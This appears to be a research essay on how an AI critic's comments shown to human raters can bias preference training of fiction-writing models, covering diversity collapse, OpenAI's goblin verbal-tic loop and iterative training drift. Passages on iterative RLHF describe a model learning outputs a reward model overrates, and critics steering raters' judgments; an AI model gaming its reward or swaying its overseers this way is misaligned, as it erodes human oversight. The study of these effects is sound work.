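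If the writer moves towards something the critic likes but the reference model rarely wrote, that is better evidence of the critic's influence than if it does more of what was already common. For example, if only 40% of the reference model's endings are tidy, the same typicality bias lowers the share to 30.8%, while the same critic raises it to about 50%. This evidence is still not conclusive, because unassisted readers might like the rare ending too. A critic may also favour familiar text, in which case its influence overlaps with typicality bias.

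### How released models narrowed

Released models can write fiction with little variety. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo) five near-identical prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per prompt. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

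Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels, and the 11 words were also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data. They were more common in the stories used for its post-training, particularly in the later stages:

| Stage of OLMo 3's post-training | Stories in the data | Share with any of the 11 words |
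|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples (SFT) | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes this as tracing the pattern all the way back to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno write that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain their dominance in the output, because even in the last stage nearly nine in ten stories lacked them. For preference pairs, they counted the words only in the accepted story. Showing that the preferences rewarded lighthouses would also require knowing how often the rejected stories had them. They could examine only OLMo's data, so it is a guess that the other three developers used similar data.

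The formula helps explain the jump. If a reference model wrote such stories 3.8% of the time, roughly their share of all OLMo 3's post-training stories, a 63–37 preference for them would raise that to 88% at a beta of 0.1. This is only a rough calculation, since OLMo 3's training didn't follow the formula and its developers may have introduced the preference in some other way. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the models learned to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories, and were left with the lighthouse as a safe subject, but they leave testing this to later work.

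In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through four stages of training. They cut off human stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and had each version of the model write five continuations. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*. The rest came from a set of writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish.

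The table below gives three measurements of the *New Yorker* continuations. The first column of figures shows how unevenly a story moves between topics from one sentence to the next. This value is high when a story lingers and then jumps, and low when it moves in regular steps. The second column shows how far the overall style is from that of the human continuations, and the third shows how much style varies from story to story.

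| Continuation by | Unevenness of topic changes | Distance from human style | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.105 | – | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's fiction varied six times as much as the human authors', so its level of variety is a poor target. Training reduced variety from above the human level to below it. The emotional content also moved past the human level. Sentences of conflict fell from about 47% of the base model's continuations to 7.5% of the final model's, compared with 20% for the human authors, while neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for the human authors.

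Most of the fall in stylistic variation between stories came with SFT. But when Li and colleagues compared the model's five continuations of the same opening, SFT left 83% of the base model's variation, and DPO reduced it to around 40%. SFT seems to have made the model's style more uniform across stories, while DPO seems to have made its continuations of the same opening more alike. The change from the base model to the SFT model is hard to interpret because the base model continued the text directly, while the later versions received an instruction in a chat format.

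Li and colleagues also checked three other model families and found flatter emotion in all three after training. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat, and they say they have located the change but not its cause.

Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. One, called Think, imitated reasoning examples from two other models during SFT, and the other, Instruct, went on to imitate examples from a wider range of sources. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during SFT and only 4% more during DPO, while Instruct lost 38% during SFT and 23% more during DPO. SFT used no ratings, so a writer can lose most of its variety before any critic is involved.

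The base model's 16 answers to each creative writing prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, on a scale from 1 (all the same) to 16 (all wholly different). Both trained versions fell to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred their answers to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who checked only quality would have seen a clear success and missed the loss of variety.

These results conflict on which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarises work in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened in Think. The data probably matter more than whether the method is SFT or DPO. None of the three studies compares ratings made with and without critiques, but they show how much a writer's output can narrow, which gives a rough baseline for detecting a critic's effect.

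### Measuring variety in a writer's stories

Measuring variety takes many stories for each prompt. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, took 50 from each of three models for each of three prompts. They turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how similar every pair was on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same with 87 stories that people had written for the same prompts, and calculated

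diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity of AI stories) / (1 − average similarity of human stories)

A ratio of 1 means the model's stories differ from one another as much as people's do. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.446, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.485. When Azad and Baten compared plot summaries instead of full texts, the ratios rose to between 0.509 and 0.594. Part of the similarity was therefore in the wording, but the plots were also more alike than people's. The stories were only about 100 words long, which left less room for them to differ than a novella would.

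The human comparison matters because prompts differ in how much freedom they allow. Two stories about a parachute that fails to open will have much in common whoever writes them. The choice of human stories also affects the result. In *Narrative Flattening*, the trained model was much closer to stories from the public website than to those from *The New Yorker*, so a developer who compared it only with the website's stories would have found little wrong.

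Average similarity hardly changed between 40 and 50 stories per prompt, so samples of that size seem large enough to measure it. Measuring how common an ending is requires more stories. With 50, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 400.

Developers need the counts as well, because averages can hide a specific habit. Two stories may differ in setting, plot and voice and still both end with a reunion. Readers who don't know which writer produced a story can label its ending and tone, and a program can pick out names and settings, as Hamilton and Mimno's did. Squaring each category's share of the stories and adding the results gives the probability that two stories chosen at random fall into the same category. If endings are labeled as either tidy or not, that probability is 50% when the shares are equal, 52% when they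 are 60–40, and 97% when 98.3% of the stories end tidily.

Counting distinct words can be misleading, because a model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less so. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing test, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, the trained model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Suppose 60% of a writer's stories, counted across many prompts, end tidily. It might end 60% of its stories tidily on every prompt, or it might always end tidily on six prompts out of ten and never on the others. In the second case, someone who asks for the island novella ten times gets the same kind of ending every time, even though the overall share suggests variety. To distinguish the two cases, the developer should calculate variety within each prompt before averaging across prompts.

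A writer may also produce varied stories for each prompt but use the same voice across prompts, whether for a ghost story, a comedy or a war story. Li and colleagues found something like this. By their measure of distance, the styles of the human sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. Comparing how much the writer's stories differ across prompts with how much human stories differ across the same prompts shows whether the writer still responds to what it is asked for.

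Stories can also lack variety across models. A reader tired of lighthouses and characters named Elias in one model's stories may find them in another company's too. If several developers used the same critic, their writing models could become more alike even if each still produced a range of stories. A developer can test for this by comparing its model's stories with other models' stories written from the same prompts.

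Length affects nearly all these measures. A longer story is more likely to mention a lighthouse, and a critic that keeps flagging missing detail may well make stories longer. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using the same number of sentences from each continuation. That won't work for endings, since cutting a story short removes the ending, so the developer should compare whole stories of similar length. The developer should also keep the prompt and sampling temperature fixed. Azad and Baten found that raising the temperature increased the diversity ratio for every model and task. Zhang and colleagues raised diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times by prompting for several responses with their probabilities.

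Incoherent stories make variety look higher than it is. Karouzos and colleagues addressed the same problem on tasks with checkable answers by also measuring diversity among correct answers only. On tasks that required following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing among the correct answers, so most of the narrowing was real. On short programming problems, only 38% was still missing, and the rest of the loss came from mistakes that the trained models no longer made. For fiction, readers would first have to set aside the stories that make no sense, without knowing which writer produced them. They should keep odd but coherent stories, or the filter will remove some of the variety being measured.

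### Training two writers to isolate the critic

The most direct way to find out how a critic affects fiction is to train two writers that differ only in the ratings used to train them. Both start as copies of the same reference model. The developer collects one set of story pairs and randomly assigns raters either to read critic A's comments on them first or to read the stories alone. The developer trains one reward model on the assisted ratings and another of the same design on the unassisted ratings, then uses each to train one writer with the same prompts, beta and number of steps.

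Comparing the two writers separates the critic's effect from the effects of typicality bias and SFT, since typicality bias affects both groups of raters and both writers inherit whatever narrowing SFT caused. If the unassisted writer also becomes repetitive, the critic is responsible only for the difference between the two writers. That difference also includes any change in raters' preference for familiar text, which the critic might strengthen or weaken.

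In the running example, both writers start with tidy endings in half their stories. At a beta of 0.1, the formula predicts that the unassisted writer will stay at 50% and the assisted writer will reach 98.3%. Real writers will probably differ less, but even a much smaller gap would be easier to see in the stories than the original 10-point shift was in the ratings.

Assisted ratings may differ from unassisted ones in strength as well as direction. If critiques make raters agree more often about everything, all the reward differences grow, which has the same effect as lowering beta, so the assisted writer would narrow more even if the critic had no consistent taste. The assisted writer would narrow less if critiques shrank the gap between good and mediocre stories, as arguments shrank the gap between right and wrong answers in Palta and colleagues' experiment. The developer should therefore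 train each writer at several betas and also compare the two at equal divergence from the reference model. A preference for tidy endings that persists in that comparison is more likely to reflect the critic's taste.

The comparison needs several training runs of each kind of writer, because two runs on identical data can produce writers that behave differently. If the tidy share varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% power takes about five or six runs of each kind. Generating thousands more stories from one run doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Ideally, some of the runs would use newly collected ratings, since otherwise the result could depend on one unusual set of raters.

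The ratings are likely to be the main expense. The groups of 385 judgements that could detect a shift in ratings are far too small to train a reward model. *Rewarding Creativity* used screenwriters' labels for more than 4,000 pairs. At the rate that Sathya and colleagues paid for stories of about 400 words, 4,000 judgements would cost about £10,000 for each writer, and judgements of novellas would cost many times more.

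New readers who have never seen the critic's comments should judge the results. They should check for continuity errors as well as say which stories they prefer, because the assisted writer may have improved in some ways and worsened in others. For example, it may contradict itself less but repeat its endings more. The developer would then have to decide whether the improvement is worth the repetition, and a single quality score would hide this tradeoff.

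Training two more writers would make the cause clearer. One would be trained on ratings from people who wrote down their own reasons, and the other on ratings made with critic B's comments. If critic A's writer moves towards tidy endings and critic B's towards open ones, while new readers like both kinds equally, the difference is hard to explain except by the critics' tastes.

The two original writers could also turn out much the same even though critic A clearly changed the ratings. The reward model may not have learned a preference for tidy endings, or a strong penalty may have kept the writers close to their starting point. The developer can tell these apart by checking the reward model's scores on the matched pairs and then training again with a weaker penalty (a lower beta).

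## Deciding what to carry into the next training round

When a training round ends, the developer has a new writing model, its stories, a set of ratings and a critic, and can reuse any of them. Each could carry critic A's preference for tidy endings into the next round, and the raters could too if the same people come back.

### How one round can shape the next

The writer model itself is the most direct route from one training round to the next. Developers often start the next round from the latest writer and also make it the new reference model, so the KL penalty measures distance from a model that earlier training has already changed. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this as typical when DPO runs over several rounds, and warns that if noisy preferences have misdirected the model, the error carries into the next round's objective. Kim and colleagues also followed this practice with their co-evolving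 critics.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a basic form of reinforcement learning makes the best answers extremely rare even as the average reward rises. Progress then stalls for a very long time, and a penalty for moving away from the original model, the reference, doesn't prevent this. Periodically making the latest model the new reference does help, because a strong penalty can keep each stage easy while the model still reaches the best answers. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's methods among those that reset the reference.

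Their "best answers" are the ones with the highest reward, which is what a developer wants when the reward measures whether a sum is correct. When the reward contains a critic term, a method that reliably reaches the highest reward will also reliably produce the kinds of endings the critic scores highest.

The writer's stories can also become examples for the next model to imitate. OpenAI has documented this for a stylistic habit, though not in fiction.

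The next critic may be a copy or close relative of the writer. Saunders and colleagues built such a critic by training one model to write both summaries and critiques. The idea that the critic inherits the writer's taste is still conjecture, and the preference for predictable stories among Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges changed little.

Old ratings can also carry a critic's influence into the next round, because they cost too much to throw away lightly. Suppose the developer drops critic A after one round, but 70% of the next dataset still consists of ratings made with its comments, and the rest are unassisted. Suppose also that raters in the combined data choose the tidy story 57% of the time. At a beta of 0.5, a writer trained from the original reference would end 63.7% of its stories tidily, even though critic A is no longer in use. That figure is calculated, and nobody has measured the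 effect on story ratings.

Fresh ratings don't fully solve the problem, because the writing model produces the stories that people rate. If half its stories end tidily, half of all random pairs contain one tidy and one open ending. If 91.9% end tidily, only 15% of pairs contain both kinds, and the reward model gets little new evidence about open endings. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a loop like this can go wrong even without a critic. The model being trained learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those outputs can reinforce the mistake. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

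Finally, raters may grow used to a style. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that people's preferences may drift towards the tendencies of the models they use. It is just as plausible that raters tire of the style, since someone who has read forty reunion scenes may want something different. No published study has followed fiction raters from one training round to the next, so even the direction of any change in their preferences is a guess.

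### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a verbal habit passed from one model to the next. The account begins with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

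Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The mentions were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

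This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI then searched the examples that its next model, GPT-5.5, had imitated during supervised fine-tuning, and found many mentions of both creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

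OpenAI attributes the model's frequent mentions of creatures to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to mention a creature, so the model learns to mention creatures more often. Some of its outputs then become SFT examples, and training on them strengthens the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even when Nerdy was excluded from the comparison. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as banning talk of the creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously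 relevant to the user's query".

The evidence for the loop is good but incomplete. OpenAI investigated its own models and reported no experiment that removed the loop's links one at a time. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from its SFT examples, from a reward that OpenAI hadn't yet removed when training began, or from both. The case also didn't involve critiques or fiction. It does show that a developer can retire the source of a habit and still find the habit in the next model.

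A critic's taste, such as a preference for tidy endings, would be harder to trace than overuse of a word like "goblin", because there is no single word to search for in the dataset. It's also unclear how often habits survive from one model to the next. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

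### The running example over several rounds

With critic A's comments, the reward for a tidy ending is 0.405 higher, and one round of training at a beta of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a tidy ending by 2.25. If each new writer becomes the next reference and the critic pull stays constant, the same factor applies every time:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × 2.25ⁿ

The tidy share rises from 50% to 69.2% after one round, 83.5% after two and 91.9% after three. After five rounds it reaches 98.3%, the same as after one round at a beta of 0.1. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that describe images, derives the general rule that if the reference moves at every stage, the final model is roughly optimal for the sum of the stages' rewards. Running n rounds with the same reward and a moving reference therefore has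 the same effect as dividing beta by n. Resetting the reference partway through a single training run would also have this effect if each stage reached its optimum.

If the developer keeps the original reference, every round has the same target, and the tidy share stays at 69.2% however many rounds follow.

A moving reference also makes the drift look smaller than it is. The divergence in endings from the previous writer is 0.076 nats in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.031 in the third, so the drift appears to slow. The divergence from the original writer is 0.076, 0.245 and 0.413 nats. A developer who moves the reference should still keep a copy of the original and measure drift from that.

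Correcting the reward doesn't necessarily correct the writer. Suppose that after one round the developer drops critic A, discards its ratings, and fits a new reward that scores tidy and open endings equally. Equal rewards leave the reference's proportions unchanged, so the tidy share stays at 69.2% if the latest writer is the reference, while the target returns to 50% if the original writer is.

An intermediate choice is to let the reference move but hold it near the original. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this approach with image generators. Its first attempt updated the reference every 32 training steps, but the reference drifted until it could no longer restrain the training, and the images began to degenerate. In the story example, a reference whose log-odds are always midway between those of the original and the latest writer would let the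 tidy share climb to 83.5% and stop there.

### When the critic pull changes with the writer

The reward difference favoring tidy endings may change as they become more common. It could grow if the next critic is built from the new writer model and shares its bias toward them, or if raters come to like them more. It could shrink if raters tire of them or if the critiques start to flag that every story ends alike.

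In the table, the reward difference starts at 0.405 and changes by a fixed amount for each 10 percentage points that the latest writer's tidy share rises above 50%. An increase of 0.05 per 10 points is modest. If the writer ends 80% of its stories tidily, raters would choose the tidy story 63.5% of the time instead of 60%.

| Change in reward difference per 10 points | Reference model | Tidy share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
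|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Latest writer | 69.2% | 83.5% | 91.9% | Approaches 100% |
| None | Original | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| +0.05 | Latest writer | 69.2% | 86.0% | 95.2% | Approaches 100% |
| +0.05 | Original | 69.2% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| −0.1 | Latest writer | 69.2% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 90.5% |
| −0.1 | Original | 69.2% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| −0.3 | Latest writer | 69.2% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
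| −0.3 | Original | 69.2% | 41.5% | 78.9% | Swings between 13% and 95% |

With a moving reference, the writer can settle only where the reward difference is zero, meaning that raters who have read the critiques are evenly split again. If the difference stays the same or grows, there is no such point, and the writer keeps moving towards tidy endings. If it shrinks by 0.1 per 10 points, the writer settles once 90.5% of its endings are tidy. If it shrinks by 0.3, the first round overshoots the settling point, so the share of tidy endings then falls before it settles.

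With the original reference, the writer stops changing once its stories lead to ratings that would produce the same writer again. Modest growth in the reward difference then adds only about 5 points to the tidy share. A fixed reference isn't complete protection, though, because the share would settle at 92.5% if the reward difference grew by 0.2 for every 10-point rise in the share.

The last row shows that a correction can be too strong. Each writer in that row starts from the original, so it reflects only the newest ratings, which are a reaction to the previous writer. If the previous writer overuses tidy endings, the raters and critic strongly favor open ones, and the next writer overuses those. A moving reference reduces the swing here because each round changes only part of what came before.

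Nobody has measured how a critic's influence on fiction raters changes from round to round, so these rates are only illustrations. A developer could measure it by repeating the four-group test with each new critic, using new raters but the same story pairs, so that a change in the writer's stories isn't mistaken for a change in the critic.

### Models trained on their own outputs

Roe and colleagues tested whether a trait grows stronger when each new model is trained on the previous one's outputs. They gave the starting models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trait's strength out of 100.

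When each new model started from the same initial model and imitated its predecessor's answers, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of runs, it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. The trait also rarely grew when the models imitated free-form documents. It did so in 12 of 270 trials, usually with a loss of coherence.

The result was different with preference training, in which DPO taught each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the initial model. The traits could grow with every cycle, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest model and also used it as the reference. Restarting every cycle from the initial model mostly eliminated this growth, which then appeared in only one configuration and stopped after the second cycle.

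This pattern matches the calculation's prediction, but the experiment doesn't test the calculation closely. The starting model and the reference changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. No human rated the answers, and the rule for choosing the preferred answer always favoured the newer model. The models also gave advice on personal dilemmas, a very different task from writing a novella.

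The growing traits didn't always make the models obviously worse. Coherence scores generally stayed fairly high under continual DPO, though sentences became much shorter. The range of likely next words widened at first as the trait grew. A developer who tracked only coherence and variety of wording could therefore miss a growing trait.

These results and the goblin case suggest that imitation mostly preserves a habit and that repeated rewards or preferences make it grow. But imitation can also amplify a habit if somebody chooses which outputs to imitate. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which people pick one of several outputs and the next model learns from the picks. Image services already produce data like this. Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, users enlarge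 the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the enlarged pictures.

In their model, people choose each output with probability proportional to exp(reward), an extended Bradley–Terry rule. If they choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds give the same result as one round of reward training with a beta of 1/t. Critic A's reward difference would therefore raise the tidy share from 50% to 60% in the first round and to 98.3% by the tenth. With only two candidates, the share would rise more slowly, reaching 55% after the first round.

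A developer who avoids reinforcement learning and just fine-tunes each writing model on the stories that assisted raters liked would still be training on the critic's taste, in smaller steps. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop uses only chosen outputs, it converges on those with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, so some variety can survive, but only among those outputs.

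They illustrated this with a generator of small images in ten classes of everyday subjects, such as planes. At each step it produced 50,000 images, and a simulated choice based on a classifier's scores kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the generator ended up making planes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was designed to favour no class, but the proportions still became uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A critic that rewards only "coherence" might likewise shift a writing model towards tidy endings if it detects coherence more reliably in them.

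Mixing in real images at each step, with twice the weight of the selected images, kept the classes roughly even while the average reward still rose. The equivalent for a writing model is to keep adding stories from the original model or from people. By the same rule, if half the examples in each round came from the original model, the tidy share would level off at about 59% instead of approaching 100%.

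How well that remedy works depends on the amount of original material and the strength of the bias. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested it on the same kind of images, with an attacker deliberately skewing the choices. Adding real images moved the results back towards the original mixture, but a limited amount wasn't enough to defend against the attack. A critic that isn't trying to skew the ratings may bias them much less.

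If the developer also wants to preserve diversity, the outcome may have to depend somewhat on the initial model. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) modelled a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then chooses among them. They proved that no such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the initial model.

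### Chains of stories without training

Stories can narrow over repeated rounds even if the writer never changes. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o worked in networks of 25 positions arranged in a grid. At each of 25 iterations, the person or model at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Some networks contained only people, some only GPT-4o, and some half of each. In total, 879 people took part. Every network began with the same few sentences about John, who can't find his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the door.

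A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. In the AI-only networks, the ratings averaged 3.57 and rose by 0.46 from start to finish. In the human-only networks, they averaged 2.48 and didn't improve. The AI-only stories also began as the most varied, measured by how little vocabulary they shared, but their variety score fell by 0.034 from an average of 0.88. The mixed networks' score rose by 0.098, and their stories ended as the most varied.

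The fall was small, but GPT-4o soon dropped most of the original story, and words such as "celestial" and "dreams" became common in the AI-only networks. People kept John, the cat and the keys.

No model was trained during this experiment, and only the stories GPT-4o received changed between iterations. The narrowing came from a model with fixed habits selecting and rewriting stories, so the result can't show how training would change those habits. Still, when a developer has a model select and polish stories for the next writer to imitate, that step can narrow the examples before training starts. Because GPT-4o did both the selecting and the rewriting, the experiment can't separate their effects.

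*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with two rounds of review and revision. People again rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than stories from all-human chains, but this time the AI stories were less varied. The earlier networks may have understated how varied human stories are, because each network started from a single story and people tended to preserve it.

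The team then gave one role in an otherwise all-AI chain to a person. When a person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and stayed as creative as the all-AI ones, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI stages. Human revision also increased variety but lowered creativity. When a person reviewed the story and an AI model revised it using their comments, variety increased much less than it did with a human planner. New plans from people may therefore preserve more variety in the next round's training examples than human comments on AI drafts, though nobody has tested whether that variety would last through training.

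## Reducing the critic's influence without losing its help

A developer can limit critic A's influence when raters read its comments, when the reward model learns from their choices, or when the writer trains on the reward. Starting early helps, because at a beta of 0.1 a 10-point shift in the ratings becomes a 48-point shift in the writer's endings. But the evidence for the earliest remedies comes mostly from fact-checking, and searches up to October 2026 found no tests of them on raters of fiction.

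### What raters see, and when

The simplest change is to have raters record a choice between the stories before reading the critique, then choose again afterward. The first choice is an unassisted rating, and a switch shows that something changed the rater's mind. If raters who switch name the comment that persuaded them, the developer can keep the switches caused by the two-handed knot and set aside those caused by the footsteps on the stairs. Choosing first may also make raters less likely to defer to the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI model's advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

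Asking raters to choose again after reading the critique takes little extra time, since they have already read both stories. But raters may defend their first choice against valid objections as well as doubtful ones, which would lose some of the critic's help. Ratings can also change on a second look without any critique, as they did for Sathya and colleagues' readers, so a comparison group should choose twice without one. By the twentieth pair, the nineteen earlier critiques may influence even a rater's "unassisted" first choice, so the developer should compare those first choices with the choices of people who have never seen the critic's comments.

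Another remedy is to confine the critic to matters that a rater can check. It would quote the passage in which the brother loses his hand and the passage in which he ties the knot, and make no comment on how either novella ends. Jain and colleagues' raters avoided over-reliance when they saw quoted evidence without the assistant's reasoning or judgement. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared aids for people judging AI-generated answers, also supports this remedy. People who saw an AI explanation accepted more of the answers than those who had only the source document. They didn't trust the explanation any more than the document, but they came to trust the AI that had produced the answers.

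Quotations help only if raters read them. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The raters who most need to check chapter 11 may therefore be the least likely to do so, and the developer may have to make them open the passage before choosing.

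### Sorting standards from tastes

The developer also has to decide what counts as checkable. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) studied where creative professionals agree. They collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 professionals on AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The professionals compared outputs in pairs, explained their choices, and scored each output on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

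Reviewers agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how it looked. They all reacted in much the same way to illegible text or a broken layout, but one image looked like luxury fashion photography to one reviewer and cheap to another. Taste mattered more once all the outputs worked. For web pages, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 at the ideas stage to 0.33 at the final edits, by which time every model was producing acceptable pages. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 because the final edits were mostly about typography and other things with a right answer.

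Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should be reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they differ. In fiction, that would mean letting the critic comment on names, timelines, physical facts and the prompt, and leaving endings and pace to the rater. The writing model would also leave a story's ending open when a user asks.

The benchmark contains no fiction, though, and only five people judged each task. Hopkins and colleagues also say that their criteria don't divide cleanly into objective and subjective. A developer would need to repeat the exercise with stories, asking unassisted readers to rate one criterion at a time. Because readers can agree just by sharing a taste, a criterion should go on the critic's list only if someone can also point to the passage that settles whether a story meets it.

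This restriction excludes comments about a long novella's slow middle, which might be what a tired rater needs most. It also doesn't stop the critic from searching one story harder than the other. The critic should therefore report everything it finds in both stories, in the order it appears, and be allowed to report nothing if it finds nothing.

A more drastic version separates finding contradictions from choosing the better story. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI rater's judgment of a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining sentences to people, who saw quoted evidence. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. For fiction, a model could search for contradictions, a person could confirm them, and other raters could choose between the stories without seeing the findings. The developer would then subtract a penalty from the reward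 for each confirmed contradiction.

The people who express preferences wouldn't see any critiques, so the critic couldn't influence their taste. But the developer would have to decide how much to penalise a story for an impossible knot. Raters normally make that judgement for each story, and the answer is different for a detective novel than for a story told in dreams.

### Several critics, or a better advocate

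Rotating critics from different model families keeps one model's preferences from dominating the ratings, but it helps less when the critics are more alike. Suppose that critics' effects on the log-odds of choosing a tidy ending vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging over four independent critics halves the standard deviation of their combined effect to 0.2. If the effects of any two critics have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over four critics reduces it only to 0.32, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to 0.28.

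Nobody has measured this correlation for critics of fiction. It is unlikely to be zero, because Nik Khah and Bahreini's two model families overlapped considerably in what they treated as familiar. Rotating critics also requires auditing more of them, and some will be worse at finding errors. But assigning critics to pairs at random also shows how much each one moves the ratings.

Asking the critic for a story's merits as well as its faults may be less fair than it sounds. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, arguments on both sides still lowered the ratings of correct answers.

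It may work better to ask the critic to make the best case for each story, judged as the kind of story it is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper about adapting models to individual preferences, includes a prompt that could be a starting point. It tells an AI judge to read as the fiction editor of a literary magazine who would rather publish a restrained, suggestive story than a brisk one with a neat resolution. A critic could write one paragraph as that editor and another as a reader who wants the plot resolved, so that the rater would see each verdict as one kind of reader's view. The paragraphs should be short and of equal length, and the developer would still have to test whether raters end up closer to their unassisted choices.

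### Subtracting the critic's effect

Some of the critic's influence will probably still reach the ratings, so the developer should collect a random share of them without the critic. Those raters will miss contradictions that the critic would have caught, but their ratings provide a test set that it hasn't influenced. Using this test set avoids the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found with assisted labels.

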